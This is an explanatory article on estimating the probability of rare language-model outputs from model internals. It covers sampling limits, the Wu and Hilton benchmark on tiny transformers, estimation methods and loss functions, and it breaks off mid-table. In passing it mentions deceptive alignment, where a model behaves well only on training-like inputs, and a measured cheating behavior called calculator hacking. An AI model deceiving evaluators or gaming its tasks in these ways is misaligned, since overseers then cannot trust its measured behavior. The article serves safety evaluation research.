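# Estimating the probability of rare language model outputs from model internals

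## The quantity to be estimated and why sampling fails

Low-probability estimation is the task of estimating how often a machine learning model behaves in a particular way when the behavior is too rare to measure by running the model and counting. The rate might be one input in a hundred thousand, or one in a billion. Ordinary testing is of little use at such rates because, when no examples turn up, testers can't tell whether the behavior is rare or very rare. But anyone who has a copy of a neural network can read every number it computes on the way to an output, and much of the research on this problem tries to estimate the rate from those numbers instead of from examples.

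Webb and colleagues studied the problem for computer vision in 2019. Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), posed it for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). ARC is a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems behave as intended.

### The formal problem

Take an input distribution $\mathcal{D}$, meaning an exact rule for drawing inputs at random; a model $M$, which turns an input $x$ into an output $M(x)$; and a property $C$, a test that gives 1 if the output shows the behavior of interest and 0 if it does not. The quantity to estimate is

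$$p = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[C(M(x)) = 1],$$

the share of draws from $\mathcal{D}$ on which the model shows the behavior.

$C$ has to be something a computer can evaluate, but that leaves a lot of room. To formalize "the model writes buggy code", Wu and Hilton suggest handing the output to GPT-4, asking whether the code has bugs, and setting $C = 1$ if the answer ends in "YES". The running example in ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is more alarming: there $C$ is a detector that flags any action, proposed by an AI engineering assistant, that would cause large-scale harm. (ARC concedes that it does not yet know how to build one.)

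A model has no single failure rate, because the rate depends on the prompt distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often a random 40-token prompt makes a model produce a response of 20,000 tokens or more. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the probability was 0.545 when they built the prompts from that model's own vocabulary, and 0.0093 when they used the vocabulary of a small model called Qwen3-0.6B. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly sixty, but neither is wrong, because they are probabilities under different prompt distributions.

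### Tokens, logits and activations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The small models that Wu and Hilton studied have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Given a string of tokens, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position.

Software then uses the logits to choose the next token. It usually draws at random, giving token $i$, with logit $z_i$, a probability proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. A high temperature flattens the probabilities. As $T$ falls toward 0, the token with the highest logit gets nearly all of the probability. "Temperature 0" therefore means always choosing the token with the highest logit, which makes the model deterministic, so running it twice on the same input gives the same output.

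Each layer of the network between the input and the logits produces activations, which are vectors of numbers that depend on the input (512 numbers per token position in these small models). The last step, the unembedding, multiplies the final activation by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary, so a token's logit is the dot product of the final activation and that token's column. The entries of this matrix and all the others in the network are the weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input.

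A gradient gives the rate at which a chosen result of a calculation changes when each number that goes into it changes slightly. Developers train networks using the gradient of an error score with respect to the weights. For estimating rare outputs, the gradient of one token's logit with respect to the input is more useful.

With these terms the simplest version of the problem takes one line. Pick a target token $t$, run the model at temperature 0, and write $M_i(x)$ for the logit of token $i$ on input $x$. The quantity is

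$$p = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[M_t(x) > M_i(x) \text{ for every } i \neq t].$$

The target token must score higher than all 48,261 other tokens. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single tokens are of little concern in themselves, because a developer who feared a particular one could filter it out. The single-token case is useful because whether the model produced the target is unambiguous and takes one short computation to check.

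### What a count can resolve

The obvious way to estimate $p$ is to draw $n$ inputs from $\mathcal{D}$, run the model on each one, and divide the number of hits by $n$. This is naive sampling. The number of hits follows a binomial distribution with mean $np$ and variance $np(1-p)$, so the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of $p$ itself, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

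The relative error of a sampling estimate depends mainly on $np$, the expected number of hits. In an easy case from Eshra and colleagues, $p = 0.1$ and 200 samples give 20 expected hits and a relative standard error of about 0.21.

Sampling works poorly for rare outputs. Wu and Hilton allow each of their methods roughly $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ runs of the model, and their benchmark consists of target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. For a token with probability $p = 10^{-7}$, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, the expected number of hits in $n = 65{,}536$ samples is 0.0066. The chance of no hits is $(1-p)^n \approx e^{-0.0066}$, or 99.3%, and the estimate is then exactly 0. In nearly all other cases there is a single hit, and the estimate is $1/65{,}536 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, about 150 times too high. The method is exactly right on average over many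 repetitions, but a single experiment cannot give an estimate close to $p$.

| True probability $p$ | Expected hits in 65,536 samples | Chance of no hits | Samples for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.66 | 52% | $10^{7}$ |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.0066 | 99.3% | $10^{9}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.000066 | 99.99% | $10^{11}$ |

The last column comes from setting $1/\sqrt{np} = 0.1$, which requires 100 expected hits. Every tenfold drop in $p$ makes sampling take ten times as long.

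Wu and Hilton write that they chose the budget so that naive sampling would almost never give a positive estimate. This is true for probabilities of about $10^{-6}$ or lower, where at most 6% of experiments would sample the rare output at least once. The claim is too strong at the top of their range, $10^{-5}$, where nearly half of the experiments would.

An experiment with no hits still gives an upper bound on $p$. The chance of seeing no hits in $n$ samples is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% at $p \approx \ln 20 / n$, or roughly $3/n$. With 65,536 samples, that is $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the behavior occurs on fewer than one input in about 22,000, but can't tell whether the true probability is $10^{-7}$ or $10^{-20}$.

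Two things make the difference between those numbers worth knowing. The first is volume. People query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out, and at one billion queries a day a behavior with $p = 10^{-7}$ turns up $10^9 \times 10^{-7} = 100$ times daily. That sum assumes that real queries look like draws from $\mathcal{D}$. Often they will not, which is the second reason: inputs in use can differ from inputs in testing, by accident or because someone is hunting for a prompt that breaks the model, and a behavior that is very rare under $\mathcal{D}$ may be common under whatever replaces it. (Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only on inputs that look like training, is the extreme case and the one that most concerns ARC.)

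Laboratories still estimate these probabilities by counting. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has an unreleased model write the next reply, and counts the bad replies. Their study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. For new kinds of misbehavior, they fixed a detection threshold in advance at about 0.003% of traffic, which is 300 times the $10^{-7}$ of the example above. Differences between the simulated environment and the real one were a bigger problem than sampling error. They predicted that one form of cheating, which they call calculator hacking, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but after release they measured 35.2. They attribute most of that gap to the differences in environment. Better rare-event statistics would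 not have corrected this error, because the simulated conversations came from a different distribution than the real ones.

### Random inputs and random outputs

In the single-token problem, all of the randomness comes from the input $x$, which determines the output, so each input either triggers the behavior or doesn't. Related work instead fixes one prompt, samples replies repeatedly at a temperature above 0, and studies how often they are bad. The model draws each reply one token at a time, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. The probability of a bad reply to that prompt is the sum of these products over all bad replies.

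Angell and colleagues show how poorly an ordinary test can reveal this second probability. They gave safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them. With one answer per request at temperature 0, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. An automated judge labeled the answers, so false alarms could inflate the second figure. Even a judge that wrongly flags only one safe answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of safe requests over 10,000 tries. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for another model, OLMo-3-7B. Unless the judge errs far more often on Llama's answers than on OLMo's, false alarms cannot explain most of the 74%.

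Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that a sampled answer to prompt $x$ is bad. The overall rate in use is the average of $Q(x)$ over prompts drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. At temperature 0 every $Q(x)$ is either 0 or 1, so the average is the share of inputs that trigger the behavior. An overall rate of $10^{-6}$ could mean that one prompt in a million always produces the behavior, or that every prompt produces it one time in a million. In the first case, there is a trigger to find, but resampling answers to an ordinary prompt will never reveal it. In the second case, searching over prompts doesn't help because they all have the same rate.

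*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) holds the prompt fixed to isolate the search for rare outputs, but acknowledges that the risk in deployment may be an average over many inputs. Wu and Hilton's methods instead estimate the probability of a rare output over random inputs to a deterministic model.

### What access to the internals adds

Naive sampling records only whether the target logit is the largest in each run of the model. An input counts as zero whether its target logit is 0.1 below the top logit or 30 below. But each run already computes the logits, so 65,536 runs also give 65,536 values of this gap. The rare event lies in the far tail of the distribution these values are drawn from.

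Gradients indicate which changes to an input are likely to raise the target logit. Tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly, so Wu and Hilton use a standard workaround. They write an input of $k$ tokens as a table with $k$ rows and 48,262 columns, with a single 1 in each row to mark the token at that position, and treat the entries as continuous. The gradient of the target logit with respect to this table gives a linear estimate of how much the logit would change if the token at any one position were replaced by any other token. For an input of 33 tokens, one backward pass gives about 1.6 million estimates. Many will be poor because networks are not linear, but using them to choose replacements is better than drawing new inputs blindly.

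The final activation determines all the logits, so the activations that give the target token the highest logit form a region in a 512-dimensional space, and $p$ is the probability that a random input's activation falls in that region. Parulekar and Liu (2026) state the problem this way in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Activation space is continuous, unlike text, so a researcher can fit a smooth distribution to sampled activations and estimate $p$ as the share of its probability in the region, even without having found an input whose activation falls there. The estimate is only as good as the fit, which has to hold in a part of the space where there are no data.

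A tester without access to model internals can still do better than naive sampling. Eshra and colleagues use only prompts and responses, with no gradients, logits, activations or weights. They replace the yes/no property with a graded one, the length of the response, and work upward through a series of thresholds. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, they estimated a probability of $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$ from 3,700 queries. With that many queries, naive sampling would produce less than one hit on average. But they claim accuracy only for the range in which they could check the method against direct counts, and the method requires a behavior that can be measured by degree. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argued that methods using model internals are more promising for this problem than methods that don't use them.

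The strongest argument for that view is that an estimate made from the weights may not need examples at all. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string produced by a standard cryptographic function. Finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, even with gradients. But someone who can tell from the model's structure that it computes this hash can treat the output as random and estimate the probability of any given value at about $2^{-256}$.

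For trained networks, the estimate depends on assumptions. ARC also imagines a catastrophe that requires 20 separate features to be active at once, each active on one input in 100. Multiplying the 20 probabilities gives $10^{-40}$, which is too small to confirm by sampling. This figure is correct if the features are independent, but if all 20 always activate together, the true probability is one in 100.

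## Small transformers whose rare outputs have been counted

An estimate of a rare probability has to be checked against the correct value. Wu and Hilton obtained correct values by choosing models small enough to run billions of times and counting their outputs. Their test set is still the common benchmark for the single-token problem, and Parulekar and Liu reused its models, input distributions and counted probabilities in 2026.

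### The models and the inputs

The three models are transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers from TransformerLens, a software library for studying the insides of networks. They were trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, and CodeParrot, a collection of Python code. They are tiny by current standards. The largest part of each model is a vocabulary-sized matrix, such as the unembedding, with 512 × 48,262 (about 24.7 million) weights.

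Wu and Hilton wrote eight input distributions for them, some resembling code and some resembling ordinary language:

| Name | What an input looks like | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| hex | a string of hexadecimal characters | development |
| camel | Python tokens run together in CamelCase | development |
| colon | Python tokens, the last one a colon | development |
| if | Python tokens, the first one "if" | development |
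| caps | "He screamed" or "She screamed", then capitals and punctuation | test |
| english | English words | test |
| spanish | Spanish tokens | test |
| icl | a repeated pattern of letters and words | test |

The abbreviation icl stands for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. An icl input is a list of items such as "A for American" that breaks off after the "for" of the last item. The model normally continues with a word that starts with that item's letter. A rare output is any token that the model almost never ranks first as the next token, across lists with different letters and words.

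In all eight distributions, every token is drawn independently of the others. The positions don't have to be alike: a fixed word such as the "for" in icl has probability 1 at its position, and the positions around it vary. The probability of a whole input of $k$ tokens is then a simple product,

$$\Pr(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \Pr(x_i).$$

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution and corrects for the change afterwards, which requires the exact probability of each input under the original distribution. For these inputs, calculating that probability takes one multiplication per token, whereas nobody can calculate it exactly for a sentence in natural English. Because the tokens are independent, a method can also swap one token for another without changing the probabilities at any other position.

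The drawback is that the inputs are not text anyone would write. An english input is a string of English words with no grammar, because each word is chosen independently.

### Counting to four billion

At temperature 0 a model outputs one determined token for each input, so a single set of runs gives a count for every token in the vocabulary. For each of the 24 pairs of model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.29 billion) random inputs and recorded the output tokens, for a total of roughly 100 billion runs.

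For each pair, they then picked 256 targets at random from the tokens with a counted probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The hex distribution had fewer than 256 such tokens on the two larger models. Parulekar and Liu list 2,048 targets for the 1-layer model (the full 8 × 256), 1,951 for the 2-layer model and 1,927 for the 4-layer model. If hex accounts for the whole shortfall, it supplied 159 targets for the 2-layer model and 135 for the 4-layer model. The benchmark has 5,926 targets in all.

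These counted probabilities, usually called "ground truth", are estimates from naive sampling and so have sampling error. In $2^{32}$ runs, a token of probability $10^{-5}$ is expected to appear about 43,000 times, which gives a relative standard error of 0.5%. At $10^{-7}$ the expected count is 429 and the error is 4.8%, and at $10^{-9}$ the expected count is only 4.3 and the error is 48%.

The noisy end of the range is also well populated. Grouping the targets by the number of hits behind them, and adding up the three models in Parulekar and Liu's breakdown, gives:

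| Hits in $2^{32}$ runs | Counted probability | Targets | Relative error at the low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ to $4.4 \times 10^{-9}$ | 1,310 | 45% |
| 20 to 49 | $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 718 | 22% |
| 50 to 199 | $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$ to $4.6 \times 10^{-8}$ | 977 | 14% |
| 200 to 1,999 | $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1,382 | 7% |
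| 2,000 or more | $4.7 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 1,539 | 2% |

For more than a fifth of the targets, the measured probability is based on fewer than 20 hits. Even a method that returned the exact probability would look wrong on many of these, typically by a factor of up to about 1.6 for the targets with the fewest hits.

Choosing targets by their counts adds a second, smaller distortion. Four hits in $2^{32}$ runs is a rate just under the official minimum of $10^{-9}$, so a token needs at least five to qualify. A token with a true probability of $5 \times 10^{-10}$, half the minimum, gets about two hits on average, but about 7% of the time it gets five or more and is included with a reference value more than twice too high. Some tokens with a true probability just above $10^{-9}$ are excluded because they happen to get fewer than five hits. The two effects don't fully cancel, because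 more tokens have probabilities below the minimum than just above it, so the lowest reference values are probably slightly too high on average.

Parulekar and Liu compared the noise in the reference values with the errors of two estimation methods, measuring both in powers of ten. The noise has a standard deviation of at most about 0.19, while the methods' errors vary from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1, depending on the method and the setting. So the noise can't explain errors of a factor of ten or a thousand. It can affect which of two similarly accurate methods scores better, particularly when the score gives extra weight to the rarest tokens, so Parulekar and Liu repeated their comparisons without the noisiest targets.

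### Keeping half the distributions back

Wu and Hilton ran their methods only on the hex, camel, colon and if distributions during development, and settled every detail before trying the other four. They did this because repeatedly adjusting a method to improve its score can fit it to the peculiarities of the test.

The development half consists of code and code-like strings, and the test half is mostly ordinary language. This makes the check stricter than a random split, since a method that depended on some regularity of Python would probably do worse on Spanish. But both halves use the same three networks and the same kind of event, so good results on the test half are no evidence that a method will work on a different network.

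Parulekar and Liu used the same split when they developed their own method. They chose its settings using 100 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. An ordinary sample of modest size is enough to measure probabilities that large, so someone could choose the settings the same way for a model whose rare outputs nobody had counted.

### A budget of 65,536 runs

Each method may use about $2^{16}$ model runs per estimate, compared with about $2^{32}$ for the reference count. With only $2^{16}$ runs, naive sampling would return zero for most targets.

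The shared limit of $2^{16}$ runs only roughly equalizes the methods' computation, because a run takes more work in some methods than in others. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) and Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) both use gradients to search for inputs that raise the target token's logit. Each gradient requires a backward pass through the network as well as a forward pass, and a backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. MHIS also draws 1.5 × $2^{16}$ samples (98,304), 50% more than the nominal limit.

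ITGIS also needs a new search for each target token, because inputs that favor one token are of little use for another. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the same batch of activations, collected from 65,536 forward passes, for every target. For 256 targets, ITGIS needs about 16.8 million forward passes plus backward passes, while QLD still needs 65,536 forward passes.

Parulekar and Liu measured what an estimate costs in practice. They included their own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which moves a population of points through activation space toward the region where the target wins. For the 2-layer model, the median costs per target token were:

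| Method | Seconds | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| QLD | 1.33 | $3.3 \times 10^{12}$ |
| ITGIS | 72 | $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ (forward passes only) |
| MHIS | 132 | $6.9 \times 10^{13}$ |
| GA-AMLS | 408 | about $3 \times 10^{15}$ |

Three of these rows omit some of the computation. The ITGIS count excludes the backward passes, which could triple it and make it about equal to the MHIS count. The QLD and GA-AMLS counts exclude the shared batch of activations. When that batch is spread over 256 target tokens, it adds almost nothing to the count for each, and QLD needs by far the fewest operations of any method. For a single token, the whole batch has to be counted, and QLD then needs about as many operations as the forward passes of ITGIS.

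Limiting the number of model runs may do little to limit total computation. GA-AMLS, for example, never runs the full model again once it has the shared batch, so it stays within budget under Wu and Hilton's rule. But for every target, it moves each of 2,000 points 900 steps at each of a series of thresholds and computes the logits at every step, which takes 1.8 million evaluations of the model's last stage per threshold.

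The ITGIS figure allows a comparison with naive sampling. If $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ operations are enough for 65,536 forward passes, then the $3 \times 10^{15}$ that GA-AMLS uses on one token are enough for about 8.5 million. With that many runs, naive sampling would average 0.85 hits on a token of probability $10^{-7}$, which is too few for a usable estimate. On a token of probability $10^{-5}$ it would average 85 hits, with a relative error of 11%, so naive sampling is competitive with GA-AMLS at equal compute on the easiest tokens in the benchmark.

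GA-AMLS compares less favorably for a full set of targets. By the same calculation, estimating all 256 tokens for one distribution on the 2-layer model takes roughly half as many operations as the original count of 4.29 billion runs, which covered the entire vocabulary. GA-AMLS should compare better on larger models, where a full run takes far more operations but the last stage grows much less, since its operation count doesn't depend on the number of layers.

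### What the counts can test

With nearly 6,000 known answers, the benchmark can show whether a method is wrong by orders of magnitude and whether its estimates are too high or too low. A method's own output seldom reveals this. Without a count, an estimate of $10^{-12}$ for a token that appears once in ten million inputs looks as plausible as the correct value of $10^{-7}$.

The dependence on counting also limits the range of probabilities that the benchmark can test. Measuring a probability of $10^{-12}$ to within 10% takes $10^{14}$ runs, about 23,000 times as many as Wu and Hilton made for each pair. Yet the strongest reason to want these methods is to learn about events too rare to count. A method's accuracy between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ is evidence about its accuracy on rarer events only if its errors follow the same pattern there, which the benchmark cannot check.

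It also includes only tokens that were the model's top output at least five times, so a method that reported $10^{-9}$ for an event with a true probability of $10^{-20}$ would not be penalized. That error would be serious for an auditor who has to say whether a model is capable of some behavior at all.

The testbed also differs from real use. ARC described it as a "simple setting" for comparing methods. Parulekar and Liu point out that it leaves out natural prompts, whose words depend on one another, and failures that unfold over many generated tokens. They add that nobody has tested whether the error patterns found in networks of 1 to 4 layers persist at modern scale.

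*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* gives reference values for larger models, covering 60 rare tokens in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 66 in Google's Gemma-2. The GPT-2 Small values range from about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ for the token "ActionCode" to $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for "cowork", much the same range as Wu and Hilton's. But in this paper the prompt is fixed and the randomness comes from sampling the output, so methods that search over inputs, such as ITGIS and MHIS, can't be tested against these values without being redesigned.

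## Scoring an estimate of a very small probability

Researchers rank methods by how close their estimates come to the counted probabilities. They measure this with a loss, a formula that turns the error in each estimate into a number. The method with the lowest average loss ranks first.

The most familiar loss is squared error, $(p-q)^2$, where $p$ is the true probability and $q$ the estimate. It is useless here because the probabilities differ so much in size. Overestimating a probability of $10^{-5}$ by a factor of ten gives a loss of $8.1 \times 10^{-9}$. The same mistake on a probability of $10^{-9}$ gives a loss of $8.1 \times 10^{-17}$, a hundred million times less, so the most common tokens determine almost all of the average loss. Squared error also scores an estimate of 0 better than any estimate more than twice the true probability, because the loss for 0 is only $p^2$. A program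 that printed 0 for every token would therefore beat a method whose estimates were all three times too high.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if reporting what one believes maximizes one's expected score. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) summarizes this as "honesty is the best policy." When the quantity to report is a single number, such as $p$, the honest report is its expected value.

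Suppose a tester's evidence makes it equally likely that $p$ is $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. The expected value is about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. At a billion queries a day, that is about 5,000 bad outputs a day on average (either 10,000 or 1). The tester's best answer under a proper loss is $5 \times 10^{-6}$, but under an improper loss some other answer scores better, and researchers who tune a method to score well will push its estimates toward that answer.

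As Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, explains, a loss has this property for the expected value if and only if it is a Bregman function. To build one, take any convex function $\phi$, draw its tangent line at the estimate $q$, and measure the gap between the curve and the line at the true value $p$:

$$\phi(p) - \phi(q) - \phi'(q)(p - q).$$

Choosing $\phi(x) = x^2$ gives squared error, so squared error is proper, and its failure on rare outputs is purely a matter of scale.

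### The Itakura–Saito loss

Choosing $\phi(x) = -\ln x$ gives the loss that Wu and Hilton used, named after the Itakura–Saito divergence from speech processing:

$$D_{\mathrm{IS}}(p, q) = \frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

Econometricians score forecasts of volatility with the same choice of $\phi$, according to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026). The loss is 0 when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. It depends only on the ratio $p/q$, so a given relative error gives the same loss whether $p$ is $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. An estimate ten times too low has $p/q = 10$ and a loss of $10 - 2.30 - 1 = 6.70$, while one ten times too high has $p/q = 0.1$ and a loss of $0.1 + 2.30 - 1 = 1.40$.

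An alternative is squared error in log space, $(\ln p - \ln q)^2$, which also depends only on the ratio but treats the two directions alike:

| Estimate wrong by a factor of | Itakura–Saito, too low | Itakura–Saito, too high | Log-space squared error, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 6.70 | 1.40 | 5.30 |
| 100 | 94.4 | 3.62 | 21.2 |
| 1,000 | 992 | 5.91 | 47.7 |

The Itakura–Saito loss grows in proportion to the factor by which an estimate is too low, but only with the logarithm of the factor by which it is too high. Wu and Hilton give the example of an estimate of $10^{-10}$ for a true probability of $10^{-100}$. The loss is 206, far more than squared error would give, but an estimate only 213 times too low has the same loss.

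Log-space squared error is easier to interpret, but it isn't proper. The tester who considers $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ equally likely gets the best expected score by reporting the midpoint on the log scale, $10^{-7}$. That estimate implies 100 bad outputs a day, but the average over the two possibilities is 5,000. Wu and Hilton acknowledge this problem and report log-space results only as a supplement.

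### Zero estimates and the fitted correction

Both of these losses are infinite when $q = 0$, so a single estimate of 0 would make a method's average loss infinite. Importance sampling often returns 0 because none of the inputs it samples produces the target token.

Wu and Hilton's remedy was to adjust the estimates before scoring them. They replaced each estimate $x$ with

$$a x^c + b,$$

and chose $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimize the loss, with a separate fit for each method on each input distribution. On a log scale, $a$ moves all the estimates up or down by the same factor and $c$ stretches or compresses their range. The constant $b$ acts as a floor. It barely changes the large estimates, but it turns every 0 into $b$.

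Wu and Hilton used leave-one-out cross-validation to avoid scoring the fit on the same tokens used to produce it. They fitted the constants to all the tokens but one, scored the one left out, and repeated this for every token.

Naive sampling gets a finite score in the same way. Its estimates are nearly all 0, so the fit turns them into a single constant, and ARC uses the loss of the best possible constant as naive sampling's score. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, that constant is the mean of the true probabilities. For tokens spaced evenly on a log scale from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, the constant would be $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$, with an average loss of 2.38. A method's loss has to be below roughly 2.38 to show that its estimates carry any information about individual tokens.

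Parulekar and Liu object that the fit depends on the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application. Cross-validation doesn't remove this dependence, because it withholds the true probability of one token but still uses those of all the others, and a developer who could measure those directly would have little need for an estimate.

The fit can also hide errors that would matter in use. If a method's estimates are all exactly ten times too low, its raw score is 6.70, much worse than the constant's 2.38, but the fit sets $a = 10$ and the score becomes a perfect 0. A method that returned the square of every true probability, such as $10^{-14}$ for $10^{-7}$, would also get a perfect score, with $c = 1/2$. To a developer, an estimate of 0 means that the behavior never happens, but the benchmark scores it as if it were $b$. In Wu and Hilton's plots of the fitted estimates,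 the zeros lie along a horizontal line at height $b$.

The fit has some merit because it measures how well a method separates rarer tokens from more common ones, and a developer who knew a method's bias could correct for it. They might estimate $a$ and $c$ from tokens with probabilities above $10^{-5}$, which ordinary sampling can measure, and apply the same correction to rarer ones. But the bias may change for rarer tokens. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD, which recombines sampled activations, overestimates more severely as tokens get rarer, so a correction learned on common tokens would be too small. The floor $b$ is even harder to learn from common tokens, because it mostly replaces estimates of zero on the rarest ones.

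Wu and Hilton refitted the constants for log-space squared error, so the scores under the two losses are for different adjusted estimates. Each fit moves a method's estimates toward the level that scores best under that loss, which removes much of the penalty for being too high or too low overall. That may be why Wu and Hilton saw the same pattern under both losses, while Parulekar and Liu, who scored most of their comparisons without a fit, found that the ranking depends on the loss.

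### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

In July 2026 Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that stays finite at 0 and so needs no fit. They call it the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. With $p$ still the true probability and $q$ the estimate (their paper swaps the letters), it is

$$B_\varepsilon(p, q) = \int_p^q (t - p)\,(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\, dt.$$

The integral runs from the true probability to the estimate. At each value $t$, it adds the difference between $t$ and the true probability, multiplied by a weight, $(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$. When the estimate is too low, the differences are negative but the integral runs backward, so the result is still positive. The weight is largest near 0, so underestimates receive a large penalty, and a larger $\alpha$ increases it. The small positive number $\varepsilon$ keeps the weight finite at $t = 0$.

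*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) describes how proper losses can be built from yes-or-no decisions, which gives the weight a practical meaning. Suppose a precaution costs a fraction $t$ of the harm it would prevent. It is worth taking if $p$ is greater than $t$. A tester who relies on $q$ makes the wrong choice whenever $t$ lies between $p$ and $q$, and the expected loss from that choice is $|t - p|$ times the harm. The SPB loss adds up these losses over all values of $t$. A large $\alpha$ gives the most weight to the cheapest precautions, which are worth taking even against very unlikely harms.

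With $\varepsilon = 0$, two familiar losses are special cases. At $\alpha = 0$ the integral is half the squared error. At $\alpha = 2$ it is

$$\int_p^q \left(\frac{1}{t} - \frac{p}{t^2}\right) dt = \ln\frac{q}{p} + \frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

which is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss.

To see how the loss depends on scale, let the estimate be $m$ times too high and substitute $t = pu$:

$$B_0(p, mp) = p^{2-\alpha} \int_1^m (u-1)\,u^{-\alpha}\, du.$$

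The integral depends only on the relative error $m$, but the factor in front of it depends on $p$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an error on a token of probability $10^{-5}$ therefore counts 100 times as much as the same relative error on a token of probability $10^{-9}$. Parulekar and Liu cancel this factor by multiplying each token's loss by $p^{\alpha-2}$ ($q^{\alpha-2}$ in their notation).

For an estimate $m$ times too low, the same steps give an integral with $u^{\alpha-3}$ in place of $u^{-\alpha}$. The two integrals are equal when $\alpha - 3 = -\alpha$, so the loss is symmetric at $\alpha = 1.5$, where a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of 2.96. When $\alpha$ is above 1.5, an underestimate gives a larger loss than an overestimate by the same factor, and the reverse holds below 1.5.

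This weighting has a drawback. Parulekar and Liu argue that it leaves the loss proper, because the weights don't depend on the estimates and the average is still lowest when every estimate equals the truth. But log-space squared error is also lowest when every estimate equals the truth. The difference appears when the truth is uncertain. The expected weighted loss is then lowest at

$$q = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p^{\alpha-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[p^{\alpha-2}]},$$

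which equals the expected value of $p$ in general only at $\alpha = 2$. For the tester torn between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, the best answer at $\alpha = 1.5$ is $10^{-7}$, just as it is under log-space squared error. The unweighted loss is proper for every $\alpha$, but of the scale-neutral versions only the one at $\alpha = 2$ is.

The choice of $\varepsilon$ matters mainly for estimates of 0. Parulekar and Liu suggest setting it to one hundredth of the smallest true probability divided by the largest error factor of interest. In their main comparison at $\alpha = 1.5$, they use $3.5 \times 10^{-12}$. The penalty for an estimate of 0 is then about 30 for a token of probability $10^{-9}$, 334 at $10^{-7}$ and 3,377 at $10^{-5}$, so these penalties make up almost all of the score of a method that returns many zeros. Their size is partly arbitrary, since making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times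 smaller makes them about ten times larger. When Parulekar and Liu varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude, their main comparisons between QLD and their own activation-space method almost always held, but the losses of the two importance sampling methods changed steeply.

A last parameter, $\gamma$, which Parulekar and Liu call the rarity premium, gives extra weight to rare tokens. It changes the weight to $p^{\alpha-2-\gamma}$, so a token that is ten times rarer counts $10^\gamma$ times as much. A rough calculation from the benchmark's counts suggests that $\gamma = 1$ puts about four fifths of the total weight on targets that appeared fewer than 20 times, which have the noisiest reference values.

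The SPB loss still uses the true probabilities to measure the errors and to set $\varepsilon$ and the weights. But it doesn't adjust the method's estimates, so it scores the numbers a developer would receive.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

An auditor who underestimates the probability of a dangerous behavior may approve a model that goes on to show it. Overestimating the probability may delay a harmless model, or lead the auditor to spend weeks looking for a failure that hardly ever occurs. Underestimation is clearly worse if the behavior could cause a catastrophe, but how much worse is a judgment about consequences and can't be determined from the properties of the estimators.

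Parulekar and Liu suggest settings for four uses. The last column, worked out from their formula with $\varepsilon = 0$, gives the cost of a tenfold underestimate divided by the cost of a tenfold overestimate:

| Use | $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | Cost ratio |
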